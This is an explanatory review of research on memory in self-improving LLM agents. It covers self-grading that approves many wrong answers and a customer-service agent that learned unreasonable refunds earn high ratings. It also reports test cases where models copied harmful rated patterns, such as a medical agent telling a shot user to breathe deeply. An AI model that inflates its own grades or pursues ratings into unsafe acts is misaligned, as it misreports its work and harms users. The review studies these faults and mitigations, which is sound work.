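Outside a benchmark, there is often no correct answer to check against, so agents grade their own work. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade their own answers to factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The researchers checked the answers slightly differently for different models, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

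Inflated scores matter more when an agent uses them to decide which memories to reuse. Suppose a memory holds 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and the software is 7.4 times as likely to retrieve an answer with a score of 1 as one with a score of 0. If every right answer scores 1 and every wrong answer scores 0, wrong answers make up 5.5% of what it retrieves. If 31% of the wrong answers score 1 instead, that share rises to 14.7%.

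Even if the software ignores the scores when it searches, a model that sees them may put more trust in a wrong answer marked as correct. Asadolahi and colleagues model the resulting feedback with two equations. Here p is the share of trusted memories that are wrong, and e is the agent's error rate:

e = e₀ + κp

p = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

Suppose an agent with a clean memory gets 40% of its answers wrong (e₀ = 0.4), and the grader approves half of the wrong answers (ℓ = 0.5) and all of the right ones (s = 1). If wrong memories had no effect on later answers, 25% of trusted memories would be wrong. The parameter κ measures how strongly wrong memories raise the agent's error rate. With κ = 0.38, roughly the value the researchers measured in an agent that writes database queries, the wrong share settles at 37%.

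#### The refund

An agent can also draw a bad lesson from an accurate record. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. The researchers conclude that it had learned to associate refunds with high ratings.

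This explanation is plausible, but it relies on one event that came shortly before the change in a single simulation. A removal test could check it by repeating the later rounds several times with the refund in memory and several times with it deleted.

The refund also differs from a useless restart because it probably did cause the high rating. A randomised test would confirm that refunds please customers. But the rating leaves out what the refund costs the company, so better evidence about cause and effect would not correct the agent's policy.

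In a more controlled test, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each paired a history of rated actions with a new request for which the highly rated action was wrong. In one, a medical agent with a history of reassuring patients told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the harmful pattern in more than 60% of cases, but none behaved unsafely without the memories. The researchers designed the cases to expose this fault, so the figure doesn't measure how common it is in practice.

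### Changing the instructions

Nakayashiki tried two changes to the lesson-writing instructions. One added a note telling the model to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. After the better tool failed by chance, this note lowered the average rate of choosing the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other change used a single instruction for both successes and failures, and told the model to say so if nothing needed to change, which lowered the rate to 3.1%.

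The results varied between the six models that the original lessons had clearly misled:

| Model | Original instructions | Judge the decision | One instruction, with a no-change option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
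| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

Neither change reliably helped Mistral Large 4. The single instruction also makes two changes at once, removing the separate instruction for failures and adding permission to recommend no change. A factorial experiment could test them separately and together.

All the failures in the study were temporary, so the agent was right to ignore them. If a tool had broken permanently, a lesson that nothing needed to change could have kept the agent using it. Developers would need to test the same instructions on lasting faults before relying on them.

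Instructions to the model that reads the memories have helped less. When Shao, Ren and colleagues told models to use the memories only for reference and to decide independently, unsafe choices in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. A later report from the same laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), concluded that such reminders give "only superficial protection".

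### Correcting the scores

In tests by Asadolahi and colleagues, asking a stronger model to grade the memories again did little to correct inflated scores. The original scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth. Corrections based on GPT-5.4's grades raised this to 0.32, while a majority vote of three models left it nearly unchanged at 0.21. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them gave little new information. Corrections based on outside evidence that the checker looked up raised the correlation to 0.81.

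The agent's work improved less. On BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, an agent without memory got 52.4% right. It got 54.0% with self-graded memories, and 56.9% when the researchers lowered the scores of memories they flagged as suspicious. About 90% of the flagged memories were wrong. If demoting a good memory hurts as much as demoting a bad one helps, the method improves results as long as more than half of the flagged memories are wrong.

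More accurate scores address mistakes in grading, but they don't show whether a particular action contributed to a success, so the upload program's lesson about restarting would remain.

### Keeping counts

Instead of a rule, the upload program could store a table of what it tried and what happened:

| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, then retry | 7 | 3 |
| Plain retry after the same wait | 0 | 0 |

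A rule like "Restart before retrying" hides the empty row.

Xiong and colleagues tested a method that keeps part of such a record. Their software deleted a stored run if it had been retrieved often enough and the tasks that used it had gone badly on average. With the strict check, this raised success from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model did the grading, success on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

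This method records how tasks went when the agent used a memory, but not how similar tasks went without it. A useless memory will look valuable if the software retrieves it mainly for easy tasks, and a helpful one may be deleted if the software retrieves it for hard tasks. The software could get the missing comparison by sometimes withholding, at random, a memory it would otherwise have retrieved, and recording the result whether or not it withheld the memory.

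The model might restart the service even without the lesson, so withholding the lesson doesn't always withhold the action. Suppose it restarts the service 95% of the time with the lesson and 20% without it, and uploads succeed 89% of the time with the lesson and 74% without it. The lesson then raises the success rate by 15 percentage points. With the lesson as an instrumental variable, the estimated effect of a restart is 0.15/(0.95 − 0.20) = 0.20, or 20 points. Detecting the 15-point difference takes about 100 uploads of each kind, compared with 59 when the program controls restarts directly.

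Counts of past results may not be enough to prevent mistakes if the agent also keeps its written lessons. Every model in Nakayashiki's study had access to a log of hundreds of results for both tools, but the lesson from a single failure still led some of them to choose the worse tool. The study had no group without the log, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the counts prevented.
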